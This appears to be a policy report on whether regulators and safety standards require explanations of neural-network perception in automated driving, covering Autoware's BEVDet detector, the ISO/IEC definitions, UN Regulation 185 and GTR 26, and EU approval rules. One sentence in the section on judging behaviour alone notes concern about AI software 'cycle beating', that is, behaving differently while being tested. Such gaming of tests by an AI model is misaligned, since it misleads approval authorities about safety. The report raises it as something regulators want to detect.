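# Explaining neural-network perception in automated driving: what regulators and safety standards require, and what explanation methods can deliver

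## What a perception network does and what it means to explain it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained time, even if only under set conditions. Most of these systems rely on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a large collection of labelled examples. In an ADS, these networks handle most of the perception, which means turning sensor data into a description of the surrounding objects, their types and their positions. Nobody can tell why a trained network gave a particular output just by inspecting it. If it fails to report a pedestrian, its engineers can usually establish that it failed, but not what in the scene caused the failure.

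Lawmakers, standards bodies and crash investigators still want some explanation of a perception network's output. Researchers offer several kinds, including saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that a method estimates influenced the output, and counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have had to differ for the output to change. Whether these meet the demands depends on what one means by an explanation and who wants it.

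### One camera frame, from pixels to brakes

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of an automated vehicle into perception, localisation (finding the vehicle's own position), planning and control. Few companies publish what happens inside those stages. Autoware, an open-source project for automated driving software, publishes these details down to individual settings, and one of its configurations uses only cameras.

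The detector in that configuration is a network called BEVDet. According to Autoware Foundation's *BEVDet for Autoware*, its input comes from six cameras around the vehicle, and the software first shrinks and crops each image from 900 by 1600 pixels to 256 by 704, an eighth of the original pixel count. The network receives each image as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums them and passes the sums through a simple function. The results, called features, go on to the next layer. Features in the early layers of image networks tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones respond to larger mixtures of pattern, many of which have no name. BEVDet places the features from all six images on one map of the ground seen from above, with 0.8-metre cells reaching about 51 metres from the vehicle on each side,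 and merges in features from eight adjacent frames.

The network uses this map to produce three-dimensional boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a heading, one of ten class labels (pedestrian, bicycle, traffic cone and so on) and a score between 0 and 1. Later stages treat the score as the probability that the object exists, but the network computes it from its weights, just as it computes the other values. Boxes that score below a cut-off are discarded. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* gives the cut-off as 0.2 for BEVDet and 0.35 for the project's standard lidar (laser scanning) detector. TIER IV's *autoware tensorrt yolox*, which documents a detector that draws flat boxes on single camera images, also gives 0.35. People chose these values, and any choice involves a trade-off. Low-scoring boxes are sometimes real objects that are partly hidden, as *ByteTrack*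 (2021) points out, but keeping all of them adds many objects that don't exist. As a compromise, the tracking method in that paper first matches high-scoring boxes to objects known from earlier frames, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the known objects that remain.

Autoware uses its own tracker to link the boxes over time. It predicts where each known object should be, matches the new boxes to those positions, drops stale tracks and opens new ones. Ten times a second it publishes a list of objects, each with an identity number and a velocity. An object that one detector briefly misses stays on the list. Another module predicts each object's path from the lanes on the map. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, the planner receives these objects, the state of the traffic lights, the location of obstacles that may have no label, and a grid that marks blind spots.

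Unlike the perception network, the planner follows rules that people wrote. The documentation of Autoware's obstacle-stop module lists the conditions for a stop. The object's type must be on a list of types to stop for, and its sideways distance from the planned path must be below a set margin. For objects that cross the path, the module also compares when the car and the object would each reach the collision point. If the conditions hold, the module inserts a stopping point at a set distance before the object and calculates the deceleration the car needs. If that deceleration is harsher than a set limit, the module cancels the stop, because its designers did not intend it for emergencies. The controller turns the resulting plan into braking. Each condition has a name and a value in a settings file, and an engineer can check them one at a time.

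### Where the reasons run out

In an invented case, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, and the car drives on without braking. Its recorder has stored every image, intermediate value and setting. The log shows that the detector gave the pedestrian a score of 0.17, below the cut-off of 0.2, so it sent no box to the tracker, and the planner had no pedestrian on its list. This sequence does not explain why the score was 0.17 rather than, for example, 0.6.

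The log does not help explain why the network produced 0.17. An engineer can rerun the network on the stored images, get the same number and inspect every multiplication. But the program code consists of general operations that run identically for pedestrians, traffic cones and empty road, so no line contains a condition that this pedestrian failed to meet. No single weight contains one either, because each weight helps compute nearly all the outputs and was set in training to a value that, together with millions of others, lowered the overall error on the training data. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) note in TS 6254, their specification on explainability, that people usually cannot understand decision criteria held in millions of parameters, even with full access to them. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the transport think tank attached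 to the OECD, adds that even an algorithm's own designer may be unable to explain an outcome from the disclosed code.

The modular design at least lets investigators see which component failed. An end-to-end model, a single network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or a control command, may not allow even that. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites a design that maps a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a high-level command directly to a driving action, without producing an object list. If a car with such a model hit the pedestrian, investigators could not readily tell whether the network's features contained no information about the person or contained information that had too little effect on the output.

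*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and also counts under it many models that keep structured intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a hybrid. Its components exchange learned embeddings, which are strings of numbers with no assigned meaning, but the system also outputs objects and road layout explicitly so that other software can check the plans. Such an object list is weaker evidence of what shaped the plan than Autoware's, because Autoware's planner works from its list. When a plan also draws on embeddings, a pedestrian on the list may have had little effect on it. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) gives this worry some support, finding that learned correlations without a coherent causal basis frequently affect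 the predictions of end-to-end driving models.

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo warns that models that go directly from pixels to steering risk "black box failures". It has added a separate layer on the vehicle that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo has an interest in making this warning, since it competes with firms that favour single end-to-end systems and criticised their approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Still, the validation layer shows that a safeguard can block a bad plan without anyone knowing why the model proposed it. The layer would not protect the pedestrian behind the van if it relied on the detector that missed them.

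### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and Atakishiyev and colleagues use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. But the standards do contain definitions that make the distinctions illustrated by the missed pedestrian.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system. ISO/IEC's wording requires appropriate information to reach the relevant stakeholders, which can include design choices, performance, limitations, data sources and labelling protocols. TS 6254 expressly excludes transparency from its concept of explainability. A separate standard, published in November (ISO, 2025), provides a taxonomy of information elements for transparency. The car that missed the pedestrian is about as transparent as a car can be if the manufacturer hands over the logs, the weights and a description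 of the training data.

Interpretability means that people can assign meanings to elements or features inside the system. ITF takes this definition from DIN SPEC 92001-3, a specification from the German standards institute DIN (2023). The detector would be interpretable, at least in part, if engineers could show that a group of its features responds to human legs and that these features stayed near zero in the fatal frames.

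ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans understand. The technology trade association ITI (2022) uses the same wording and adds that the aim is to answer the question "why". TS 6254 (2025) rephrases the definition to require that a given human audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The audience matters because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to the pedestrian's family. An explanation of the miss might be that the van hid the lower half of the body, and that the score would have been 0.5 with the legs in view. The log doesn't contain this explanation, so the error remains unexplained even though the car is transparent.

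TS 6254 is loose about what counts as a reason. It accepts a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision process, but it also accepts a justification, which only has to be sufficient for choosing the decision and assumes nothing about what actually affected the system. "It was getting dark" might pass as a justification for the low score even if the van was what lowered it. Such an explanation would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed rather than what looks plausible to a person. The specification even allows an explanation for end users to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness. That is reasonable for a loan applicant who wants to know which part of an application to change, but it is a serious drawback for someone who has to judge whether a car is safe.

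Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation describes how the model arrived at one output, here the 0.17. A global explanation describes how the model produces outputs in general, for instance that partial occlusion lowers pedestrian scores more than darkness does. An explanation of one kind does not provide the other kind. ITF cites a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors in which the proportion of people missed was on average 20% higher for children than for adults. This difference is a good reason to examine the training data, but it cannot show that a detector missed any particular child because they were a child.

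Most explanations of perception networks, including saliency maps and counterfactual images, are post hoc, meaning they come from a separate method applied to the trained model without changing it. Because the method is separate, it is always an open question whether its explanation is faithful to what the model computes. The alternative is to build a model whose structure contains its decision criteria in a form people can follow, which ISO/IEC call intrinsic interpretability. Experts disagree about whether this reduces performance. The ITF report states that machine-learning algorithms become less explainable the better they work, but it also records a view from its expert roundtable that there need be no trade-off, and that industry should develop explainable models for vehicles instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. BEVDet was not built to be intrinsically interpretable,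 so only testing and post-hoc methods are available for it.

### Who asks, and what they would do with the answer

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who need explanations into three groups, which are end users and society at large, technical staff, and regulators together with insurers. For perception failures, it helps to separate regulators who approve vehicles from those who investigate crashes, because they need different answers. This gives four groups that might ask why a car misses pedestrians.

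The development engineer uses an explanation to decide what to change. If the van caused the low score, the remedy may be more training images of half-hidden people; if the dusk did, it may be a different camera. Engineers can modify the system's inner workings, so they can use explanations in those terms, which would baffle most other people. They can also accept an uncertain answer, since the next round of tests will show whether the repair helped. If an explanation is unfaithful, they lose time on the wrong repair.

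The approval assessor typically has no crash to examine. In many countries a new vehicle needs type approval, the procedure by which an authority certifies a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. In others, such as the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance. For an ADS, the assessor has to consider the operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions the system was designed for. The assessor may also examine a safety case, a structured argument, with claims and supporting evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The assessor's questions are global, such as what makes the detector miss pedestrians and how often that happens within the ODD. Depending on the answers, the assessor grants approval, refuses it or requires a narrower ODD, perhaps one that excludes dusk. Test statistics can answer much of this without an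 explanation. An explanation becomes valuable when it identifies a condition that the tests left out, but it can become outdated if a software update replaces the network it described.

A crash investigator needs to explain one event. Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", posed by the International Telecommunication Union, in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses. The main clues would be records of what the vehicle detected and which rules it applied. In the invented case, those records would take the investigator as far as the 0.17, and going further would require a local explanation. That explanation must be faithful, because the investigator's purpose is to make a recommendation that prevents the next crash, and a plausible but false explanation can end the inquiry. ITF's model is aviation, where investigations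 feed back into the whole system.

The occupant or injured person usually has the least technical knowledge and the most at stake. An occupant wants to know how far to rely on the car. A short, plain explanation may be enough if it is true, but unfounded reassurance encourages too much trust. An injured person wants someone to answer for the injury. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a responsibility gap, when it remains unclear whether a human or the system caused an accident, and a liability gap, when nobody can determine who must compensate the victim. The law determines how much the reason for the 0.17 would help a claimant. It could decide the case if the claimant has to prove a defect in the software, but if someone is liable regardless of fault, the claimant may only need to show that the collision happened.

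## The United Nations rules on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026

Countries negotiate common vehicle rules in a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its ADS is safe, and both let it choose the technology. Neither appears to require anyone to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. An assessor looking at the car that missed the pedestrian at dusk would have good grounds to demand proof that the detector works in such conditions, but could not cite a clause requiring an explanation of why the score was 0.17.

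### Who has to follow the rules

There are two texts because WP.29 administers two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a briefing by lawyers at the firm Covington, explains how they differ. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, which the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply, among others. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. GTR No. 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and is only a template for national rules. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member should start a process to adopt all or part of the template into its own rules. A member that finds it can't has to give WP.29 the reason in writing.

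The two texts share most of their technical content. Both cover every ADS, including those that may ask a person to take over. The vehicles covered include cars, buses, lorries and, under Regulation No. 185, some light four-wheeled vehicles.

Mutual recognition relies heavily on the authority that first assesses a vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a register of vehicle-regulation documents, reproduces an exchange from January 2026 in GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from another country. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. The other authorities therefore have no duty to be able to spot the mistake if the granting authority accepts a weak argument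 about pedestrians at dusk.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that it was expected to take effect roughly a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. It will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

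### What the manufacturer has to show

Vehicle regulations have traditionally set a test and a threshold, such as a maximum stopping distance. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the ADS rules, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

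The general safety level is that of "a competent and careful human driver", and the ADS must also be free of unreasonable risk. In its February comments on the draft GTR, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, objected that this level has no defined baseline and no method for demonstrating that a system reaches it. WP.29's experts have since been working on a guidance and interpretation document. A proposal for it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to resolve the problem. The human driver serves as a "technology-neutral comparator", and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, rather than how the neural network works. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour in some other way or combine approaches, and the proposal presumes none of these to be better.

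As part of the assessment, the rules require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, which is the set of responsibilities and procedures it uses to control risk over the whole life of the ADS, from development to use on the road. Under the draft guidance, the authority would verify, for example, that the company's safety policy covers its principles, its governance and the means of engaging staff in a safety culture. In the case of the missed pedestrian, an audit might establish who chose the detector's cut-off of 0.2, who reviewed it and what would prompt a change, but it could not establish that 0.2 was a good choice. The Alliance argues more generally that regulating processes does not set a minimum level of safety performance and depends on the judgement of the people involved.

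Evidence about the car itself comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the register's entry for the GTR, calls this multi-pillar validation. The rules also require the manufacturer to show that its test environments are credible. The Alliance complained that the draft even covered the qualifications of individual people who work on the simulation software. That sounds excessive, but credibility matters more for perception than for most things a simulator reproduces, because a rendered pedestrian that looks fine to an engineer may differ from a photographed one in ways that change the network's score.

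The safety case brings this material together. According to the Alliance's description of the draft, the manufacturer must supply a description of the system (including its ODD), a safety concept and the argument itself. Regulators are to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The draft also provides for an independent review of the safety case, but does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

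For the invented car, one claim might be that the ADS avoids hitting people who step out from behind parked vehicles, at any light level within its ODD. The evidence could be several thousand staged, simulated and recorded crossings, with the proportion in which the car braked in time. The manufacturer would have to argue that these crossings resemble the ones the car will meet. If too few took place at dusk, the argument is incomplete, and an assessor can discover this without knowing the network's weights. The manufacturer could run more tests, add another sensor or exclude dusk from the ODD. It could also submit a study of what lowers the detector's scores, as evidence that it had looked for failures in the relevant conditions. The rules leave that choice to the manufacturer. The later section on ISO/PAS 8800 works through such an argument for a stop-sign detector.

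An authority may also run its own tests. The draft GTR makes this confirmatory testing optional for each country and does not define the scenarios precisely. The Alliance saw a risk of duplicated work in this, but leaving the scenarios open also prevents a manufacturer from tuning a detector to a particular crossing before the test.

### After the vehicle is on the road

Manufacturers still have reporting duties after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that also commented on the draft, lists three kinds of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. The draft's thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance thinks these are too low. It says they might cover a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, or a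 car that can no longer drive itself away because of a slightly damaged sensor.

The thresholds may be too high to capture some perception failures. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then jumps clear, nobody is injured and no vehicle is towed, but the detector has failed in the same way as it would have in a collision. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers indicators that could detect such cases, including near misses and risky behaviour. It reports tests of simple measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the road user ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Neither measure requires knowledge of how the vehicle's software works. A manufacturer can use them to detect that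 something went wrong, for example with a pedestrian at dusk, but engineers then have to find the cause.

The rules also require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records safety-relevant events. Exactly what it must record was among the last points settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a 15 May proposal for the GTR to require visual images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the triggering event. GRVA adopted a revised version of the proposal package that month. In September, British experts were still listing open questions about what the vehicle should record after it leaves its ODD or falls back to a safer state.

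Another proposal in the register would require DSSAD data, whether stored in the vehicle or elsewhere, to be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a published standard. The times at which the ADS was switched on and off would also have to be available on the vehicle's own display, subject to data protection. Investigators would then not have to depend on a manufacturer's proprietary software to access the data.

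To read the data correctly, an investigator needs to know what each field means, which event started the recording and which software version was running, all of which has to come from the manufacturer's description of the system. Even then, fourteen seconds of images would show the van, the failing light and the pedestrian, but not the score of 0.17. Investigators could recover the score if the manufacturer had logged it separately. They could also try rerunning the same version of the network on the images, but the score might differ if the recorder had compressed the images or stored them from fewer cameras than the network used. The section on the Tempe crash describes how investigators have used such records.

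Japan has resisted pressure for more recording in the parallel talks on event data recorders, the older devices that store a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash. It has argued that the availability of more vehicle data alone does not justify a new requirement, and it wants someone to identify a problem with the existing rules first.

### Artificial intelligence in the two texts

A passage of the draft GTR quoted by the Alliance describes the regulation as performance-based and technology-neutral. Such a rule specifies what the vehicle must achieve, whether or not it uses a neural network to do so. The draft did, however, contain a statement on the use of AI. On 19 December 2025, a month before GRVA approved the draft, the suppliers' association CLEPA and the manufacturers' association OICA submitted a paper to clarify this statement, which they evidently thought could be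 misunderstood. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists the paper.

Neither text appears to include a duty to explain a network's output. NHTSA's outline of the draft lists requirements on driving performance, interactions with users, the management system, testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. None of these headings concerns explanation. Such a duty would most naturally belong in the safety case, where the Alliance complains about the volume of documents, the prescribed structure of the argument and the undefined qualifications of reviewers. The Alliance also objects that "awake" is undefined, so it is unlikely to have overlooked a requirement to explain neural networks. Such a requirement does not seem to have been added late either, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describes the changes made to Regulation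 No. 185 between April and June as renumbering, filled-in placeholders and amendments on fallback and data recording.

The clearest sign that the rules do not require an account of how a network reaches its decisions is a paper on end-to-end models that Japan presented in October 2026 to the group that wrote the rules. It names three concerns about the models' black-box nature: limited visibility into how they reach decisions, problems reproducing their behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss them, including possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then consider amendments. As co-chair of the drafting group, Japan would presumably have started from an existing requirement if the rules contained one.

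The guidance document might still change how authorities read the rules, because it is meant to advise on evidence and harmonise interpretation. The version submitted to WP.29 on 13 November 2026 covers subjects including the safety case, the test environments and the management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027. Such guidance can describe good evidence for manufacturers, but it would be a weak basis for a duty that the regulation does not contain.

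The UK has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. If WP.29 ever added a duty to explain, the regulation would need both the requirement and a provision on how to assess it.

### How WP.29 arrived here

WP.29 gave GRVA a mandate to work on AI in vehicles around 2020, and the first proposals met sharp opposition. In February 2021 Russia submitted a paper, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). It classed AI as software, and software as a design feature of the product, and argued that regulators should write no design requirements for AI because they should not dictate design. The Russian expert also considered the performance of AI systems impossible to verify, and suggested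 leaving any risk reduction to an audit of the manufacturer.

CLEPA disputed the word "impossible". Its expert pointed to black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and to statistical methods. CLEPA thought the real regulatory problem was that a car that keeps learning after its sale gradually diverges from the version the authority approved. GRVA ran out of time and postponed the discussion.

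Russia's two claims are hard to reconcile. The usual reason for leaving design alone is that an authority can check performance instead. If nobody can verify performance, that reason disappears, and the authority has to rely entirely on the audit. CLEPA defended the tests, which preserved the case for leaving design alone. The rules adopted five years later combine the company audit that Russia suggested with the vehicle validation that CLEPA wanted.

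Europe's motoring clubs, through their federation FIA Region I, took a similar position from the consumer's side. The federation's 2023 presentation, *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?*, acknowledges that some AI systems are opaque and that their decisions "are not explainable". It concludes that transparency should come from type approval, real-world testing and regulatory requirements. It also calls the black-box approach "a critical methodology for safety", which is probably an endorsement rather than a warning, because the list it appears in goes on to recommend tests, simulations and audits. Transparency in this sense would give consumers grounds to believe that somebody competent had tested the car, but not the reason for any decision. The one limit the federation set on the technology itself was a ban on self-learning functions during operation.

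Meanwhile GRVA was drafting a general text on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) shows how the text's status fell as the work went on. In November 2023 the text was a draft resolution, and some delegates wanted to adopt it jointly under both treaties. By March 2024 GRVA had renamed it a guidance document, and Canada and the European Commission thought that even this did not need endorsement yet. WP.29 adopted it in June 2024 as "considerations" (WP.29/1182).

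The content is cautious too. The document contains definitions, a list of uses supplied by the industry and a discussion of how AI relates to the new assessment methods. It recommends that developers validate and assess AI systems before deployment, consider safety, security and effects on society, and respect data protection. An update to an AI function should not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. Under these recommendations, someone would have to check the detector before the car goes on sale and again after a substantial retraining, but no one would have to explain what it responds to.

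The gap soon became a practical problem for approval authorities. In November 2024 the UK told WP.29 that at least six existing regulations, on subjects such as braking and steering, required a functional safety assessment, but that there was no UN framework for assessing AI in safety-critical systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) reproduces the debate, in which Germany, China and the European Commission supported a dedicated group. The United States thought a full regulatory framework premature and preferred an inventory of existing standards. OICA wanted any new group to translate general AI laws into automotive terms without adding requirements of its own.

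WP.29 set up its informal group on AI in March 2025. The group's first-year plan proved too ambitious, and in March 2026 WP.29 approved new terms of reference, which GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026) summarises. The group was to collect use cases and definitions, review existing standards and research, and write a reference document with guiding questions and answers. Sweden's representative supported the new terms but said that, in the longer run, someone needs to clarify how type-approval authorities and their technical services should assess the use of AI. Three months later, WP.29 adopted rules that require these authorities to judge the safety of systems built largely from neural networks.

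Two later texts treat model updates differently. The first, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes current practice for regulated safety systems, in which vehicles do not learn in the field and retraining creates a new software version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. The second, a Dutch presentation of October 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), proposes an "AI Management System". Manufacturers would show that they have sound processes for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and authorities would need neither test procedures for particular AI products nor a new approval for each model update.

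The Dutch proposal would make the work easier for an authority without machine-learning specialists, but it would move scrutiny further from the network in the car. If a retrained detector recognised cyclists better and half-hidden pedestrians slightly worse, a good process might catch the decline, but the authority would be relying on the manufacturer to have looked for it.

### Should authorities judge behaviour alone?

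The argument for judging perception by its performance is that a pedestrian's safety depends on how reliable the detector is, whether or not anyone can explain its errors. Authorities already license human drivers on this basis. An examiner watches the candidate drive and may check their eyesight, but doesn't ask how their brain recognises a cyclist. Consumer Reports, which wants stricter rules than the industry does, also says regulators should evaluate an ADS "as a driver". In its survey of December 2024, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test would examine perception directly, without requiring anyone to inspect the network's internals.

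Rules about behaviour also last longer than rules about design. A regulation that required a readable list of detected objects would suit Autoware's modular software but might exclude an end-to-end model that drove more safely. A duty to explain could also do harm if the available methods produce plausible but unfaithful pictures, because manufacturers would fill their safety cases with them and assessors may be more confident than they should be.

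Authorities cannot yet test behaviour thoroughly enough for these arguments to settle the matter. The Alliance itself warns that a duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, without a benchmark for how many are sufficient, creates an "infinite test space". It also cites NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics needed for ADS performance standards do not exist yet. The comparison with human drivers fails here too. A driving test can be short because the examiner knows a great deal about people in general. A candidate who notices a pedestrian in the morning will almost certainly recognise one beside a van in the evening. Testers can't assume this about a network, so they have to decide which combinations of light, clothing and obstruction to try. They could make a much better-informed choice if they knew what the detector responds to.

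Test results can also be misleading if the software behaves differently while being tested. FIA Region I apparently had this in mind when it asked that authorities be able to detect illegal "cycle beating" by AI software. Good average performance also doesn't explain why a particular failure happened. A manufacturer that knows only that the car missed one pedestrian in ten thousand can't tell whether a repair has removed the cause or only changed which pedestrians the car misses.

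The reply is a convincing argument against using behaviour tests as the sole basis for approval, but a weaker one for a legal duty to explain individual outputs. More varied tests, a second type of sensor or a narrower ODD may reduce the risk more than explaining the 0.17 would, and an unfaithful explanation would not reduce it at all. Before approval, an assessor needs a reason to believe that the tests included the conditions in which the detector fails. The UN rules require this through the scenario analysis and the argument in the safety case.

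The safety case must then be examined by someone competent. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, it could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough. The Alliance maintains that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft GTR envisages. It says this to oppose review before deployment, which would delay its members' products, but Sweden's remark and the UK's complaint suggest that the claim has some merit. A shortage of expertise is a better reason to hire and train assessors than to do without them.

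It may also become unclear who must supply the information. The UK and its approval authority have been considering whether a supplier could get an ADS approved as a separate unit, for installation in several makes of car. Their paper lists benefits, including independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, and difficulties, including withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. A carmaker that buys a perception network as a finished product may know little more about how it was trained than the authority does.

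### China and the United States

China published its own mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told GRVA that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. The requirements that GlobalAutoRegs summarises are again about behaviour. For instance, if the person in the car does not take over when asked, the vehicle must be able to change lanes, aim to stop safely at the roadside and switch on its hazard lights. The summarised requirements do not include a duty to explain what a network perceived or why.

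The United States relies on self-certification and has no federal safety standard specific to ADS. NHTSA mostly intervenes after deployment, through investigations and recalls. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), issued on 31 July, reports that the agency has begun work on performance requirements for ADS. Companies must already report certain crashes to NHTSA, under an order that it narrowed in 2025 to focus on the crashes most likely to need its attention. Consumer Reports would like these reports to include more context, such as whether the ADS had left its ODD, whether it asked a person to intervene and whether a remote operator was involved. All of this information describes events, so a company can supply it without explaining its networks.

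NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance for ADS developers, with comments open until 31 July 2027. The possible chapters closely match the structure of the UN rules and include safety management systems, safety cases, testing methods, behavioural competencies and data recording. None of the listed chapters is devoted to AI or to explaining its outputs.

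## European Union law: vehicle approval and the AI Act's transparency duties

The European Union adopted approval rules for driverless vehicles almost four years before the United Nations did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a set route, and cars that park themselves. It requires the manufacturer to explain the vehicle's functions, software architecture and safety concept, but not why a neural network failed to detect a particular person. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover vehicles. A third law, on product liability, is more likely to help someone injured by an automated shuttle, although it offers them evidence rather than an explanation.

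### What the manufacturer has to document

The documentation has three parts. A short information document accompanies the application. A formal package describes the system in detail, and the authority must keep it available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The manufacturer keeps the confidential hazard analysis but must open it to the authority's inspectors, for instance at its engineering site.

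The formal package covers the ODD, the function of each unit, the outline of the software and the mounting of the sensors, including the tolerance on their angle. It also comes close to requiring an explanation of the network, because the manufacturer must list every input variable with its working range and describe how it affects the system's behaviour. An engineer can do this in a sentence for a wheel-speed sensor, but for a camera the description depends on what counts as a variable. If the whole camera is one variable, the manufacturer can write that the system uses its images to detect road users, which is true but does not help explain why it might miss one. If each pixel is a variable, a detector like BEVDet has more than a million of them, and nobody could describe the effect of one without knowing the values of the others. The regulation does not specify which reading applies, but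 a manufacturer can comply only by treating each sensor as a single variable.

The hazard analysis must cover risks from a "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". The regulation also gives missed detections as an example of a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming that can make a vehicle unsafe even when nothing is broken. A manufacturer therefore can't leave missed cyclists out of the analysis just because no component failed.

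The authority then spot-checks whether the argument behind the safety concept is "understandable and logical" and whether the vehicle's functions implement it. Only the argument has to be understandable. Suppose a manufacturer's tests show that its detector misses one in fifty partly hidden cyclists, that a laser scanner picks up nearly all of the cyclists the detector misses, and that the shuttle never exceeds 20 km/h on streets with parked cars. An assessor can check each of these claims without knowing what the detector responds to.

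### Tests and reports instead of a look inside the network

Much of the remaining evidence comes from watching the vehicle drive. The regulation gives figures for this, which makes it more specific than the UN rules on some points. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid hitting a cyclist who crosses in front of it at up to 15 km/h, if nothing blocks the view. If something does, it only has to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For a cyclist who swerves into the vehicle's lane from alongside, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

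v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the ADS may take to start emergency braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. With a speed difference of 30 km/h, this comes to 0.94 seconds. The duty applies only if the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before swerving.

The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation cannot replace. The tests include a dummy cyclist crossing the lane, one riding ahead in the same direction, and one going straight on while the vehicle turns right across its path, where these situations fit the ODD. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions within the ODD.

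The manufacturer's reporting duties start once the vehicle is in use. If someone needs medical assistance after a collision while the ADS was engaged, the manufacturer must notify the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission without delay. It must report some other occurrences, such as driving outside the ODD, within a month, and send the authority that granted the approval a yearly report on the system's performance. The authorities and the Commission can request the data behind all these reports.

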